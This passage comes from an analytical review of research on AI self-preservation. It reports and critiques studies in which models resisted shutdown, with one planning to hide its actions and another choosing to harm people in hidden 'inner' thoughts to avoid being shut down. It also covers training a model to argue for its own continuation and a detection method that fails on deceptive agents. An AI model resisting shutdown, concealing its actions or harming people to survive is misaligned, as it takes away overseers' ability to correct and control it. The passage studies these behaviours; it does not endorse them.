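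The other two models reasoned differently. When Kimi K3 resisted, its reasoning was mostly about the people who depended on it. Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning kept returning to its assigned goal and often included plans to hide what it was doing, which the researchers think looks more like playing a part than protecting itself. The two models wrote that the episode was probably a test in 95% and 98% of cases, yet they resisted in 29% and 48%. The researchers conclude that awareness of being tested is unlikely to be the main cause of resistance. But a model that thinks it is being tested presumably doesn't think it is about to be deleted, which makes role-play a more plausible explanation.

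Role-play is a particular problem when researchers ask a model for its secret thoughts. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between accepting shutdown and harming people to avoid it. Each model had to choose once in a thought shown to users and once in an "inner" thought that would supposedly stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 0.9% of its visible thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. Lu and colleagues treat the inner thought as the one that guides action. But asking an AI that faces shutdown for its secret thoughts is much like asking for a story about a sinister AI.

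Researchers found a pattern of activity inside models that was correlated with self-preserving choices, and adjusting it changed those choices. The adjustment is better evidence than the correlation alone that something inside the model affects its behaviour. The pattern could still belong to a character that the model is playing, and these results don't show whether survival is a final or a derived aim.

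Training can make self-preservation more or less likely. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model on replies that argued for keeping it in operation. In one version, the replies gave the model a personal stake in continuing, while in another they gave only practical reasons, such as unfinished work. The first version showed more self-preservation across 36 test conversations.

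This looks like a way to build a Fiona and a Connie, but the replies with a personal stake also contained more explicit arguments for continuation, which confounds the comparison. The result still suggests that a model can learn from examples to argue for its own continuation, without reasoning that its survival would help with anything.

### Can a pattern in recorded behaviour reveal a final desire?

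Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, argues that watching an agent's behaviour can't reliably tell us whether it values survival for its own sake. He proposes to look at "latent structure" instead, and compares two types of agent:

- **Type A** maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ × aliveₜ, where aliveₜ is 1 if the agent is running at step t and 0 if it isn't.
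- **Type B** maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ × rₜ, where rₜ is the reward it gets from its task at step t.

The number γ is below 1, so later steps count for less. Type A is like Fiona without her interest in the catalogue. Type B values only its task.

Altman put both types in a simulated ten-by-ten grid with a goal square and a square that shuts the agent down. He recorded 30 runs of each type and fitted a statistical model to the recordings. The model was a quantum Boltzmann machine, which runs on an ordinary computer despite its name. He then calculated the model's "entanglement entropy", which is supposed to measure how tightly its two halves are linked. Type A's average was 0.381 higher than Type B's, and his full procedure classified all the types of agent correctly.

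However, Altman measures structure in a model of the agents' recorded behaviour, not inside the agents themselves. This structure can differ between the two types only if their behaviour differs. Their behaviour should differ a good deal, because Type A has no reason to go to the goal. The recordings also include the agent's reward and its distance from the goal. Altman compared his method with other general-purpose statistical models, but not with a simple check of whether the agent heads for the goal.

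The entropy also probably does not measure what he says it does. In his equation for the fitted model, each hidden unit depends on the recorded features, but no term connects hidden units to each other. The two halves are therefore independent given the features, and the entropy measures only how unpredictable the units in one half are.

The method also failed outside the original grid. When Altman applied the fitted model to agents in a one-dimensional corridor, the gap was −0.035, slightly in the wrong direction. In tests with deceptive agents, the method wrongly flagged 40% to 75% of those that mimicked the target behaviour, and 40% of another group with highly varied behaviour. Altman's limit for acceptable use was a false-positive rate of 25%, and he says the method isn't ready for deployment.

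A simpler test in a grid like this is to offer a reward for shutting down once the agent has collected all the task reward it can get by staying alive. Continuing to run is then worth nothing to Type B, but if γ is 0.9, it is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, to Type A. If the shutdown square holds a final reward of 0.5, Type B will go and get it, while Type A will stay away. If the task never ends, the experimenter can instead offer one large reward that the agent can collect only by shutting down.

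Agents that value both survival and their task are harder to classify. Altman built a series of them, increasing the weight on survival from 0 to 1. The average entropy rose with this weight from about 0.60 to 0.84, with a correlation of 0.934 across the 11 averages. But the standard deviation among runs with the same weight was between 0.25 and 0.43, at least as large as the whole rise. Even in his own grid, the entropy of a single run would be a poor measure of how much that agent valued its survival.
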